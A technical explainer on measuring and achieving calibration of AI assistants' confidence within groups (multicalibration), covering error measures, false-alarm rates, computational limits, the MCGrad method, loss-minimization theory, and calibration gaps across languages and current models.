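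Smoothed versions of ECE compare confidence with accuracy over a sliding range of nearby scores, which avoids the sudden jumps described earlier. Smoothing also pools more answers for each comparison, which reduces the noise somewhat. But when many groups are checked, chance still inflates the largest smoothed error.

The Multicalibration Error of Guy and co-authors is the measure described earlier that reports the largest gap in any group in units of sampling noise. *MCGrad* gives the formula. Within a group of n answers, sort the answers by score. For every stretch of consecutive answers, add up the outcomes minus the confidences, ignore the sign of the total and divide by n. The largest result is the group's gap. Then divide this gap by

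σ = (1/n) × √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x)))

which is the standard deviation that the group's average outcome would have if the stated confidences were exactly right. The measure needs no bins, since the calculation tries every range of scores.

*MCGrad* gives the example of two scores that both have a gap of 0.05, which is 20σ for one and 2σ for the other. If all the confidences were 80%, the first would correspond to 25,600 answers and the second to 256. With only 256 answers, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

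Even a perfectly calibrated score has an expected ratio of about 1.6 in a large group, because the calculation picks out the worst stretch. Taking the largest ratio over many groups raises this further. For 50 large groups that don't overlap, the standard formula for the range of a random walk gives a typical maximum of about 2.9. A Multicalibration Error of 3 would be unremarkable across those 50 groups, but strong evidence of miscalibration in a single group chosen in advance. An evaluator should report both a group's ratio and its error in percentage points, which is the ratio multiplied by the group's σ.

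### False alarms

Many evaluators will want to know which cells are wrong, not just whether any are. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 perfectly calibrated cells and flags any cell whose calibration gap is large enough that chance would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. She should expect about five false alarms, and if the cells don't overlap, the probability of at least one is 99.4%. With the 500 cells in the budget, she should expect about 25 false alarms.

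She could use a stricter threshold, flagging a cell only if chance would produce a gap at least that large no more than 0.05% of the time. This keeps the probability of any false alarm among 100 cells below 5%. But in a cell with 100 labels at 80% confidence, it raises the gap needed for an alarm from 7.8 to 13.9 points. If the assistant's real accuracy in that cell is 70%, the probability of detecting the 10-point error falls from about 68% to about 20%.

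It is usually better to keep the looser threshold and collect new labels for the flagged cells. If she labels 400 more answers in each flagged cell and tests only the new answers, again at the 5% level, an average of 0.25 of the five false alarms would be flagged again. A real 10-point error would almost always be flagged again, so her chance of finding it stays close to 68%. Following up the five false alarms takes 2,000 labels, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to give all 100 cells another 300 labels in advance.

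A cell that raises no alarm may still be miscalibrated. With 100 labels and the looser threshold, the test would miss about a third of 10-point errors. An evaluator who reports that no cell failed should therefore also state how large an error the test could have missed.

### How far is a score from being multicalibrated?

Miscalibration can also be measured as a distance, the smallest average absolute change that would make the scores calibrated. In the earlier example with scores of 49.9% and 50.1%, the ECE is 0.499 but the distance is only 0.001, because moving both scores to 50% makes them calibrated. Researchers had already defined this distance for marginal calibration. Derhake and colleagues extend it to groups and ask whether an auditor can measure the distance to the nearest multicalibrated score.

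They prove that in general no finite number of labels is enough, even with only two groups. Their example has three equally common kinds of case. For an assistant, the groups could be "medicine" and "recent events", with recent medical questions belonging to both. The assistant gives every answer 50% confidence:

| Kind of question | Groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older medical questions | Medicine | 80% |
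| Recent medical questions | Medicine, recent events | 20% |
| Other recent questions | Recent events | 80%, or very slightly more |

If the last accuracy is exactly 80%, average accuracy is 50% in both groups. The flat score is then multicalibrated, and its distance is zero.

Now suppose the last accuracy is 81%, which makes average accuracy on recent events 50.5%. Within medicine, a calibrated score must be either 50% for both kinds of question or their true accuracies, 80% and 20%. Within recent events, it must be either 50.5% for both kinds or their true accuracies, 20% and 81%. Recent medical questions are in both groups but can have only one score, and 20% is the only value that works in both. The only multicalibrated score is therefore the true accuracy of each kind, and the flat score's distance from multicalibration jumps to about 30 points.

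The same jump happens if the last accuracy is 80.1% or 80.001%. An auditor would have to know whether it is exactly 80%, which no finite sample can establish. Even distinguishing 80% from 80.1% with reasonable confidence would take several hundred thousand labels on that kind of question alone. Derhake and colleagues show that the distances to low-degree multicalibration and to calibrated multiaccuracy have the same problem.

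Auditors can still check multicalibration despite this result. In the example, the group-wise errors change only slightly when the accuracy changes, with the error on recent events rising from zero to half a point, and an auditor can estimate these errors from a sample. But she can't conclude from a small group-wise error that a small adjustment would fix the score. Derhake and colleagues prove this for the largest distance to calibration within any one group, weighted by the group's mass. They construct a score for which this measure is tiny, but halving the measure would require a large average change to the predictions.

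They then repair the distance to multicalibration by smoothing out the jumps. If the groups cover all the questions, the smoothed distance equals the distance to the nearest score that is multicalibrated on the groups and on all their intersections. In the example, "recent medical questions" becomes a group, so the smoothed distance is 30 points even when the last accuracy is exactly 80% and the error can't be seen in the two original groups.

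However, the number of labels needed to measure it can grow exponentially with the number of groups. The proof compares two situations in which k groups create 2ᵏ⁻¹ equally common cells and the assistant gives every answer 50% confidence. In the first, every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. In the second, the assistant is always right in half of the cells and always wrong in the others. A single answer from a cell can't distinguish the two situations, since it is equally likely to be right or wrong in both. The auditor needs at least two answers from the same cell to see whether they agree. With 41 groups there are about a trillion cells, and she would need some 1.2 million labelled answers to have a 50% chance of getting two from the same cell.

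The measure is feasible when there are few cells and none is rare. Derhake and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of labels, which they describe as loose. It is proportional to ℓ⁴/(ε²γ), times a logarithmic factor, where ℓ is the number of cells and each cell holds at least a share γ of the questions. For four cells with at least 10% of the questions each and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 26 million before constants and the logarithmic factor, although 6,400 labels would be enough to measure average accuracy in each of those cells with a standard error of 1 point.

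## How much computation does it take?

Computation is no obstacle when the list of domains is short. With 50 domains and ten confidence levels, the patching algorithm compares 500 averages before each patch, which takes a laptop well under a second. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when the list contains every group that a family of simple rules can define, which is the kind of list Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had in mind.

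### Checking every group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound their algorithm's running time by the product of the number of groups, the time it takes to decide whether a case belongs to a group, and a factor that depends on the tolerance and the minimum group mass. The time grows linearly with the number of groups because the algorithm uses no assumptions about how they relate to one another, so it must check every group before it can stop.

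Suppose each question has 100 yes-or-no attributes, and the list of groups contains every combination of four, such as "medical, recent, about a dose, not in English". There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four attributes and 16 ways to set them, which makes about 62.7 million groups. Each pass through the list takes about 1.25 million times as much work as it would with 50 domains. The bound on the number of labelled answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it increases less than fivefold. A developer could therefore have enough labels to find a miscalibrated group but not enough computing time to look for it.

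The developer can skip the search if the assistant's true chance of being right follows a pattern simple enough to learn directly, because the true probabilities are multicalibrated on any list of groups.

### The search as a learning problem

Otherwise, the developer needs a way to find a miscalibrated group without checking each one. Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2021) defines it for yes-or-no labels. For example, if some rule in a given class predicts the label correctly at least 55% of the time, the learner must return a rule that is right at least 51% of the time. "Agnostic" means no rule in the class has to fit the labels well, and "weak" means the learner only has to do slightly better than chance.

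Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn the search for a miscalibrated group into this task. Working on one confidence level at a time, they first correct its overall average, then label each answer with half the difference between its confidence and its outcome. In the capitals-and-citations example, where every answer has 80% confidence, a correct answer gets (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1 and a wrong one gets (0.8 − 0)/2 = +0.4. The labels of the 500 citations sum to +40 and those of the 500 capitals to −40.

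A rule that outputs +1 for a citation and −1 for a capital has a correlation with the labels (the average of output times label) of (40 + 40)/1,000 = 0.08. This equals the group's 16-point error times its mass of 0.5. Every miscalibrated group produces a correlated rule like this, so a weak agnostic learner will find one whenever a group's error is large enough to matter.

The learner can return a cruder rule than the group itself, such as "the answer contains a year in brackets", with a correlation of only 0.02. The algorithm can still use it by lowering the score 4 points where the rule outputs +1 and raising it 4 points where the rule outputs −1. This lowers the Brier score by 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, whereas a 16-point change using the exact rule lowers it by 0.0256. Progress is slower, but the number of corrections still has a limit, for the same reason as in patching, so the whole algorithm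 is fast if the learner is fast.

However, the proof requires it to detect very small correlations. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, ten confidence levels and groups with at least 5% of the cases, it must detect a correlation of 0.000025, which corresponds to an error in a combination of group and confidence level that holds only 0.05% of all cases.

### Why no general shortcut exists

The connection also runs the other way. Suppose someone has a fast algorithm for multicalibration and wants to use it as a weak agnostic learner, on data where some listed group's rule predicts a yes-or-no label better than chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proceed as follows:

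1. If one label is clearly more common than the other, always guess the common one.
2. If the group is very small, its rule says "no" almost everywhere, so always guessing "no" does nearly as well.
3. Otherwise, train a multicalibrated score to predict the label, and guess "yes" wherever the score is above 50%.

The last step works because the labels are roughly balanced overall, so a rule can beat chance only if the share of "yes" labels in its group differs from 50%. Multicalibration then moves the group's scores away from 50%, and calibration over all cases ensures that cases scored above 50% are mostly "yes" and cases scored below 50% are mostly "no". If the listed rule is right 60% of the time, a tolerance of 0.01 (with the labels coded as −1 and 1) guarantees that the guesses are right at least 50.5% of the time.

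Multiaccuracy alone would not be enough for this argument, as the harder case that Casacuberta and colleagues constructed shows.

Learning a multicalibrated score and weak agnostic learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and weak agnostic learning is hard for many classes of rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude, without a detailed proof, that under cryptographic assumptions there is a constant t > 0 such that any general algorithm needs time at least proportional to the number of groups raised to the power t.

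Pseudorandom functions show where the computational difficulty can come from. Without the secret key, no fast program can tell such a function's outputs from coin flips. Suppose each possible key defines a group, made up of the cases where the function outputs 1, and an assistant is right on exactly the cases in one of these groups. Membership in that group then perfectly predicts whether the assistant is right. With unlimited computation, slightly more labelled answers than the key has bits would usually be enough to identify the group. But a fast program that found any rule for predicting the assistant's correctness better than chance would break the function.

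No developer would list such groups for an assistant. The result rules out a method that is fast for every possible list of groups, but groups defined by a few ordinary features may still be easy to search.

Weaker standards don't necessarily avoid the search. The algorithm by Gopalan and colleagues for low-degree multicalibration needs considerably fewer labels than full multicalibration, but it also relies on a weak agnostic learner. Predicting more than two outcomes increases the computation the search needs. *Omnipredictors* (2021) bounds the number of calls to the learner by (l/w)^O(l), where l is the number of possible outcomes and w measures how much the learner is guaranteed to find. Grading answers as right or wrong gives l = 2, while a five-point scale would give l = 5 and a much larger bound.

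### Using the corrections is cheaper than finding them

A finished score contains only the patches that the algorithm made, not the groups it checked and left alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that some multicalibrated predictor has size

O(s/(α⁴γ))

where s is the size of the largest rule that defines a group, α the tolerance and γ the minimum group mass. Each patch adds one copy of a group's rule, a check of the current score and an addition, and the rest of the formula limits the number of patches. The number of groups doesn't appear in it. A search through 62.7 million groups can therefore end in a score that tests only a few of them.

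The guarantee is loose. Even with a tolerance of 10 points and a minimum group mass of 5%, it allows the finished score to use 200,000 copies of a rule, before constant factors. A developer runs the search once, and again whenever she recalibrates, but she has to compute the finished score for every answer.

### MCGrad: naming features instead of groups

With MCGrad, a method from Meta, the user names only features, such as age and country, and the method searches for miscalibrated combinations of them. Its developers chose this design because they found that many of their engineers struggled to say which groups mattered.

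MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits the cases by simple questions ("is the user over 40?") and assigns a number to each final group, called a leaf. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. MCGrad gives the trees the current confidence score as an extra feature, so a leaf can be "recent medical questions with a score between 75% and 85%", which is the kind of set that the patching algorithm corrects.

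One round is usually not enough. After the first round, the errors average roughly to zero in regions defined by the old score, but multicalibration requires this in regions defined by the new score. MCGrad therefore feeds the new score back in and trains again. If the score stops changing, the old and new regions are the same and the condition holds. In practice, MCGrad stops when another round no longer lowers the log loss on held-out data. If even the first round doesn't lower it, MCGrad returns the original score unchanged.

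To limit overfitting, MCGrad also requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the cases in each leaf to be at least 20. At 90% confidence each case contributes 0.09, so a leaf needs about 220 cases. At 99% it needs about 2,000. An assistant that is nearly always very confident would therefore need many labelled answers in a narrow domain before MCGrad could correct it there.

Trees search greedily, choosing one split at a time, so they are not guaranteed to find every miscalibrated group. In the earlier example with medicine and recent events, splitting on either feature alone exposes no error, so a tree may never make the first split it needs to reach the miscalibrated combinations.

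### Tests on public data and at Meta

*MCGrad* reports tests on 11 public datasets of about 11,000 to 3.2 million cases each, on tasks such as predicting income, health insurance or mortgage approval. Every method corrected the same simple model, a logistic regression. The table shows the average reduction in the Multicalibration Error, the measure of statistical evidence described earlier. "Generated groups" are a large set of feature combinations, and "named groups" are a short list that researchers specified in advance.

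| Method | Reduction, generated groups | Reduction, named groups | Time per prediction with 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | about 20 microseconds |
| One set of depth-two trees on named groups (DFMC) | 11.9% | 51% | 1,292 microseconds |
| Patching (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues) | 1.4% | 36% | 5,019 microseconds |
| Isotonic regression, which ignores groups | 9.6% | 16% | not reported |

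MCGrad had the lowest error on ten datasets for generated groups but on only five for named groups, where its average lead over DFMC was small. DFMC and patching received the named groups directly, while MCGrad received only the features. A developer who has a good list of domains therefore has more to gain from MCGrad's speed than from its accuracy. Its prediction time stays nearly constant because it never checks group membership.

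Stopping MCGrad after one round, instead of repeating the process, more than doubled the Multicalibration Error on six datasets. Part of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from adding a stronger model to a weak one. On the national income data, MCGrad lowered the log loss from 0.471 to 0.392, but a variant restricted to group features lowered it only to 0.461.

The production tests started from stronger models. On one Meta platform, engineers ran live trials of 27 models to compare MCGrad with Platt scaling, which applies the same logit correction to every case. MCGrad was significantly better on 24. On a second platform, it lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and ECE for 86%.

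Some scores got worse. In a later round of 65 models on the second platform, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth, and log loss by at least 1.75%. The engineers traced most of a sample of the failures to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test cases from clearly different populations. Early stopping can't protect against this, because the held-out cases come from the same population as the training cases. On the public datasets, log loss never rose, but some other measures got slightly worse. For credit-card defaults, for example, the Multicalibration Error on named groups rose from 2.18 to 2.25.

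Seven of the paper's eight authors list Meta as their affiliation, so these are a company's results for its own method. The models are yes-or-no classifiers that work on tables of features, not chat assistants. The paper suggests that MCGrad could handle text converted into numerical vectors but does not test this.

### Do the rounds converge?

Each round of MCGrad changes one of its own inputs, so it isn't obvious that the process converges. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does under certain conditions. All five authors also worked on MCGrad.

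The main proof resembles the one for patching. Each round lowers the training loss by at least an amount proportional to the squared change in the scores. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the squared changes over all rounds have a finite sum. So after T rounds, the smallest change is at most a constant divided by √T. A small change means that the old and new regions nearly coincide. The multicalibration error on the training data therefore has a bound of the same form, and halving that bound takes four times as many rounds.

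The proof assumes that the trees fit the remaining errors almost as well as possible in every round. If they don't, the bound stops falling at a level that depends on how far short they fall. For squared error, convergence is much faster if the trees' output changes smoothly with the score, but the output of ordinary trees jumps at each split. On five regression datasets, the changes still shrank at close to this faster rate, though they levelled off somewhat on two.

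Haimovich and colleagues also bound the error on new cases, but ordinary trees don't meet the conditions for this bound either. The bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of labelled cases, so halving it takes 64 times as many labels. They don't claim this rate is the best possible.

Their experiments on held-out data are more useful to a developer. On some datasets, the error fell at first and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. With the standard update, the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases did best within two rounds, and the two with more than 20,000 did best at around round six. A developer with a few thousand labelled answers should therefore expect to stop early.

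### What an assistant adds: working out the groups

MCGrad's time of 20 microseconds applies when the features are already in a table. An assistant receives text, so the system has to determine whether a question is about medicine before it can correct the score for medical questions. *MCGrad* does not report a time for this step, so the following estimate uses assumed speeds.

Suppose a small language model labels each question with its domains. It reads a question of 500 tokens (word fragments) and 1,000 tokens of instructions describing 50 domains, then writes 10 tokens naming the domains that apply. If it reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100, this takes 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 seconds, or 12,500 times as long as MCGrad's correction. Even the slowest correction method in the table would add only about 0.005 seconds, so the choice of method would hardly affect the delay.

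The extra computation is moderate. Suppose the assistant reads the same question and writes 300 tokens, and the labelling model needs a tenth as much computation per token. Labelling then increases the computation per answer by about 19%, or about 6% if the system stores and reuses its processed instructions.

Labelling need not cause a noticeable delay, because the labelling model can run while the assistant writes its answer. A 300-token answer takes six seconds at 50 tokens a second. Only groups that depend on the answer have to be checked afterwards, and a short program can check many of those, such as "the answer contains an exact date".

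A developer can reduce the computation by training a simple classifier for each group on numerical vectors that represent the questions. With 1,000 groups and vectors of 4,000 numbers, running the classifiers on a question takes four million multiplications, or roughly a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The classifiers make mistakes, but the guarantee still holds if the developer uses the same classifiers on the calibration set. The guarantee then covers, for example, the questions that a classifier labels as medical, which may differ from the questions that are actually medical.

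The calibration set needs group labels too. The language model would take about three and a half hours to label the 50,000 answers in the earlier budget one at a time, while people would need 2,500 hours to check whether the answers are correct.

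## Does ordinary training already produce calibration within groups?

Ordinary training already does something close to patching. A patch lowers the Brier score by the mass of the patched set times its squared bias, and training adjusts a model to lower a similar loss. Suppose a model is 20 points overconfident on a tenth of its cases. Lowering its confidence on those cases by 20 points would improve the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. If a change to the model's parameters can make this correction, a good training run should already have made it. A well-trained model should therefore have few badly miscalibrated groups.

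The argument fails if the model can't represent the change. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the logistic regression with the lowest possible loss need not even be marginally calibrated. Linear models can't express a condition such as "the question is about medicine and the score is 80%". A model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities would avoid the problem, because the true probabilities are multicalibrated on any list of groups, but nobody expects a real model to be that flexible.

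### A theorem for large networks

Błasiok and colleagues prove that if a neural network is miscalibrated on any of a certain set of groups, some somewhat larger network has a lower loss. This holds even if the original network's scores are far from the true probabilities. The groups are all those that a network with k nodes (computing units) can pick out from a case and its score. The predictor is a larger network with n nodes. Patching it on a group where it is miscalibrated lowers the loss and produces a network with n + k + 2 nodes: n compute the old score, k compute the group, and two keep the result between 0 and 1.

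Showing that the network is also bad for its own size takes a counting argument. Let OPT(n) be the lowest Brier score that any network with n nodes can reach. It never rises as n grows, because a larger network can copy a smaller one, and it stays between 0 and 1. If n grows in steps of k + 2, OPT can therefore drop by more than α at most 1/α times. The steps can start from k + 2 different sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes come just before such a drop. At every other size, adding k + 2 nodes lowers OPT by at most α.

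If a network of such a size has a loss within ε of the best for that size, no patch can lower its loss by more than α + ε. A patch can always lower the loss by at least the square of the multicalibration error, measured here as bias times mass, so that error is at most √(α + ε). The paper extends the result from the Brier score to other proper losses, including the log loss used to train language models.

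For groups that 98-node networks can define and an error of 0.01, for example, α + ε must be at most 0.0001. Even with perfect training (ε = 0), up to 100/0.0001 = 1 million network sizes could be unlucky. A developer who picked a size at random between 1 and 100 million nodes would pick an unlucky one at most 1% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for small domains, because it limits a domain's error multiplied by its share of cases. Limiting the error to 10 points in a domain with 1% of the cases requires a Brier score within one millionth of the best possible for the network's size, and allows 100 times as many unlucky sizes.

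Adding a penalty for size removes the unlucky sizes. If the penalty for k + 2 extra nodes is exactly α, then no patch can reduce the loss by more than α once the sum of loss and penalty is minimized. Without the penalty, unlucky sizes may be unavoidable. Błasiok and colleagues show this for a simpler kind of predictor that can use only n yes-or-no attributes of a case. In their example, the outcome is the majority vote of many random attributes. A predictor that ignores k of them misses whatever the majority of those k reveals about the outcome, however well it uses the rest.

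The theorem describes the best network of a given size and doesn't show that training finds it. It also assumes unlimited data and computation. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) criticises the result as non-constructive for this reason. Błasiok and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that optimisation automatically produces fairness, since the guarantee weakens for small groups and doesn't cover groups that nobody can identify from the input. Large language models come close to meeting the assumption of unlimited data, because developers mostly train them in a single pass over the text, so the loss during training is close to the loss on new text.

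### Tests on tables, images and text

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how far the argument holds in practice. They measured models' calibration straight after training, after ordinary calibration methods that ignore groups, and after two kinds of multicalibration algorithm. The two kinds were patching and a family of methods by Haghtalab and co-authors that treats the problem as a two-player game. Of the nine datasets, five were tabular, two were text and two were images. Each had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, all with more than 0.5% of the cases, and the main measure was the largest smoothed ECE in any group.

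The table gives this measure, in percentage points, for MEPS, a US survey on medical care with about 10,000 cases. Each multicalibration figure comes from the setting that did best on validation data. Isotonic regression replaces each score with an observed frequency, so that higher scores never map to lower frequencies.

| Model | As trained | Patching | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
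| Small neural network | 8.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and multicalibration didn't significantly improve their worst group. The other three were poorly calibrated and benefited a lot from it. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using group information.

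Patching gives every model the same result and the same accuracy, 83.5%, probably because the best setting used all the training data for patching and left none for training the model. Without patching, the neural network reached 86.4% accuracy. Chance probably explains part of the remaining error of about 8 points, because a group with 0.5% of the cases has only about 50 people, even before the researchers set aside a test set.

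Results were similar on three of the other tables, where multicalibration improved the worst group of the well-calibrated models by at most one point. The exception was HMDA, a set of US mortgage records, where the gain was 3 to 7 points. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this task was harder and that training had left the models less well calibrated to begin with.

Multicalibration patching helped more on images and text, where it lowered the largest group error in five of six experiments. For a vision model that looks for cancer in tissue images, that error fell from about 7 points to 2. Isotonic regression lowered the largest group error in four of the six experiments. On toxic online comments, it reduced the error from 6.0 points to 3.2, while patching reduced it to 4.3. On Amazon reviews, the error started at 9.4 points and fell to 7.8 with isotonic regression and 4.7 with patching.

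Post-processing also uses data that could have trained the model. For neural networks on the mortgage records, calibration in the worst group was best when the researchers held back 40% of the data for post-processing, but accuracy was about 2% lower than when they held back 10%, the share that gave the highest accuracy. Using the same data for training and post-processing avoids this tradeoff but can make calibration worse. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that its scores look calibrated there, leaving the algorithm nothing to correct. On the mortgage records, reusing data worked about as well as holding it back, but on credit-card defaults it often made the worst group's error 5 to 10 points larger.

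Finding good settings took many attempts, many of which didn't improve on the original model. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the largest group error is already acceptable. This advice is sensible for an assistant too, because the check needs labelled answers from each domain but no new algorithm.

Later papers disagree about how often ordinary training is enough. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites the finding that, on some benchmarks, plain calibration beats splitting the data between training and multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* reports that training alone was often not enough in its own experiments, but its post-processing method was. Isotonic regression also did much worse than MCGrad in Meta's tests, but those tests measured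 the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration rather than its size in percentage points, so they could detect errors too small to matter to a user.

The models that Hansen and colleagues tested had at most 90 million parameters and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. No one seems to have directly replicated the study with much larger models.

### Calibration about meaning

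Language models may be better calibrated than other networks because of how developers train them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of image classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

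However, the loss applies to the next token, while users care about the whole answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so neither string's probability is the model's confidence that the capital of France is Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues measure that confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping them by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 mean Paris, it is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if the most common meaning is right for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

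Next-token training could produce this calibration. Suppose the most common meaning among a model's answers is right on only 60% of the questions where the model's confidence is 70%. The model could lower its loss by making that meaning less likely on all those questions. But it writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has written an answer. It can do this only if it can predict from the question how its own answers would be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

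Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of the mechanism is a conjecture with partial proofs. The mechanism predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason at length before answering or whose later training uses a different objective.

More than 650 evaluations tested these predictions on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems, a trivia set and a set of difficult factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no better calibrated.

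In another experiment, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the maths question alone. Models were well calibrated where the add-ons succeeded. The add-ons failed mainly where the model reasoned step by step, because they would have had to reach the final answer without those steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues outline a version of the same argument for groups, in which a model is calibrated on several kinds of question at once, provided it can also recognise which kind it has been given. This is encouraging for meta-calibration, since medical questions are easy to tell from legal ones. The evidence covers only four non-overlapping collections of questions, and the researchers didn't report results for individual subjects within them.

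Training also puts little pressure on a model to correct miscalibration in rare groups. A 20-point error on 0.1% of cases adds only 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00004 to the Brier score. The calibration that training produces is relative to the text the model learned from, so the researchers wouldn't expect it on a test of common misconceptions, where much of that text repeats the wrong answer.

### What later training and reasoning change

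Assistants get further training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In the same experiments, many models with this training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated.

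A simple example shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. Under log loss, the best strategy is to produce the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, producing the first answer every time earns 0.7 points on average, while the 70/30 mixture earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, which counts as 100% confidence with 70% accuracy.

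Reasoning step by step, known as chain of thought, can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a different one. If 60% of attempts agree on an answer that is nearly always right, a confidence of 60% is about 40 points too low. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder, mostly competition-level ones, so their errors could cancel in a pooled figure.

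These results concern agreement between sampled answers. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether the confidence a model states in words behaves the same way. Nakkiran also co-authored both the loss-minimisation theorem and the Hansen study, so the theory and much of its testing come from overlapping teams.

### Gaps between languages

Language is a useful test of the argument because a model can easily recognise which language a question is in. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used human-translated multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The table gives results on a general-knowledge test in 15 languages. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen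 wrong one, so 50% means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
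| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English, and in all eight the scores separated right from wrong answers better in English. Comparing two Qwen generations suggests that training data matter. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had a gap in ECE of 5.5 points. The gap was 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages but also differs in other ways. On a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3's Brier score tended to be worse in languages with less text on the web. This fits the loss argument, because an error in a rare language adds little to the training loss.

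ECE alone would be misleading here. LLaMA3 had an ECE of only 8.2 points in Yoruba, but its AUROC was 58% and its accuracy was 27.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. It was fairly well calibrated mainly because its confidence was low on nearly every question.

Some of the LLaMA3 figures may also be unreliable. In Chinese, its reported ECE is 41.9 points, with an accuracy of 23.1% and an AUROC of 50.6%. An ECE that large implies a squared calibration error of at least 0.42² ≈ 0.18. Because the AUROC is near chance, the remaining variance should be close to 0.231 × 0.769 ≈ 0.18. The Brier score should therefore be about 0.35 or more, but the reported score is 0.196. Either the two measures use different confidence scores or one of them is wrong. Aya's figures don't show this problem, and the English advantage doesn't depend on LLaMA3.

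The missing information may still exist in the models' earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues also computed confidence from those layers. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the end, starting around layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. They suggest that the last layers specialise in English output and that this worsens calibration in other languages.

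*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises work from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration outside English, especially in languages with little training text or a structure very different from English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports the same problem in models fine-tuned to output a probability for each option, and traces it to both the base model and later training.

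### Current assistants

Recent assistants are better calibrated overall than their predecessors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus's ECE fell from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.069 in version 4.6, although version 4.5 was worse than both. A human tester still had the lowest ECE.

A model can have a low overall calibration error but large errors in particular domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.096 on that benchmark. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked for confidence before and after solving a problem, and the same model's ECE on logic problems was 0.341 before and 0.472 after. Its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after solving. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 on logic before solving. Both models did better on trivia questions. The two studies used different questions and methods,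 so the comparison is rough, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to method alone.

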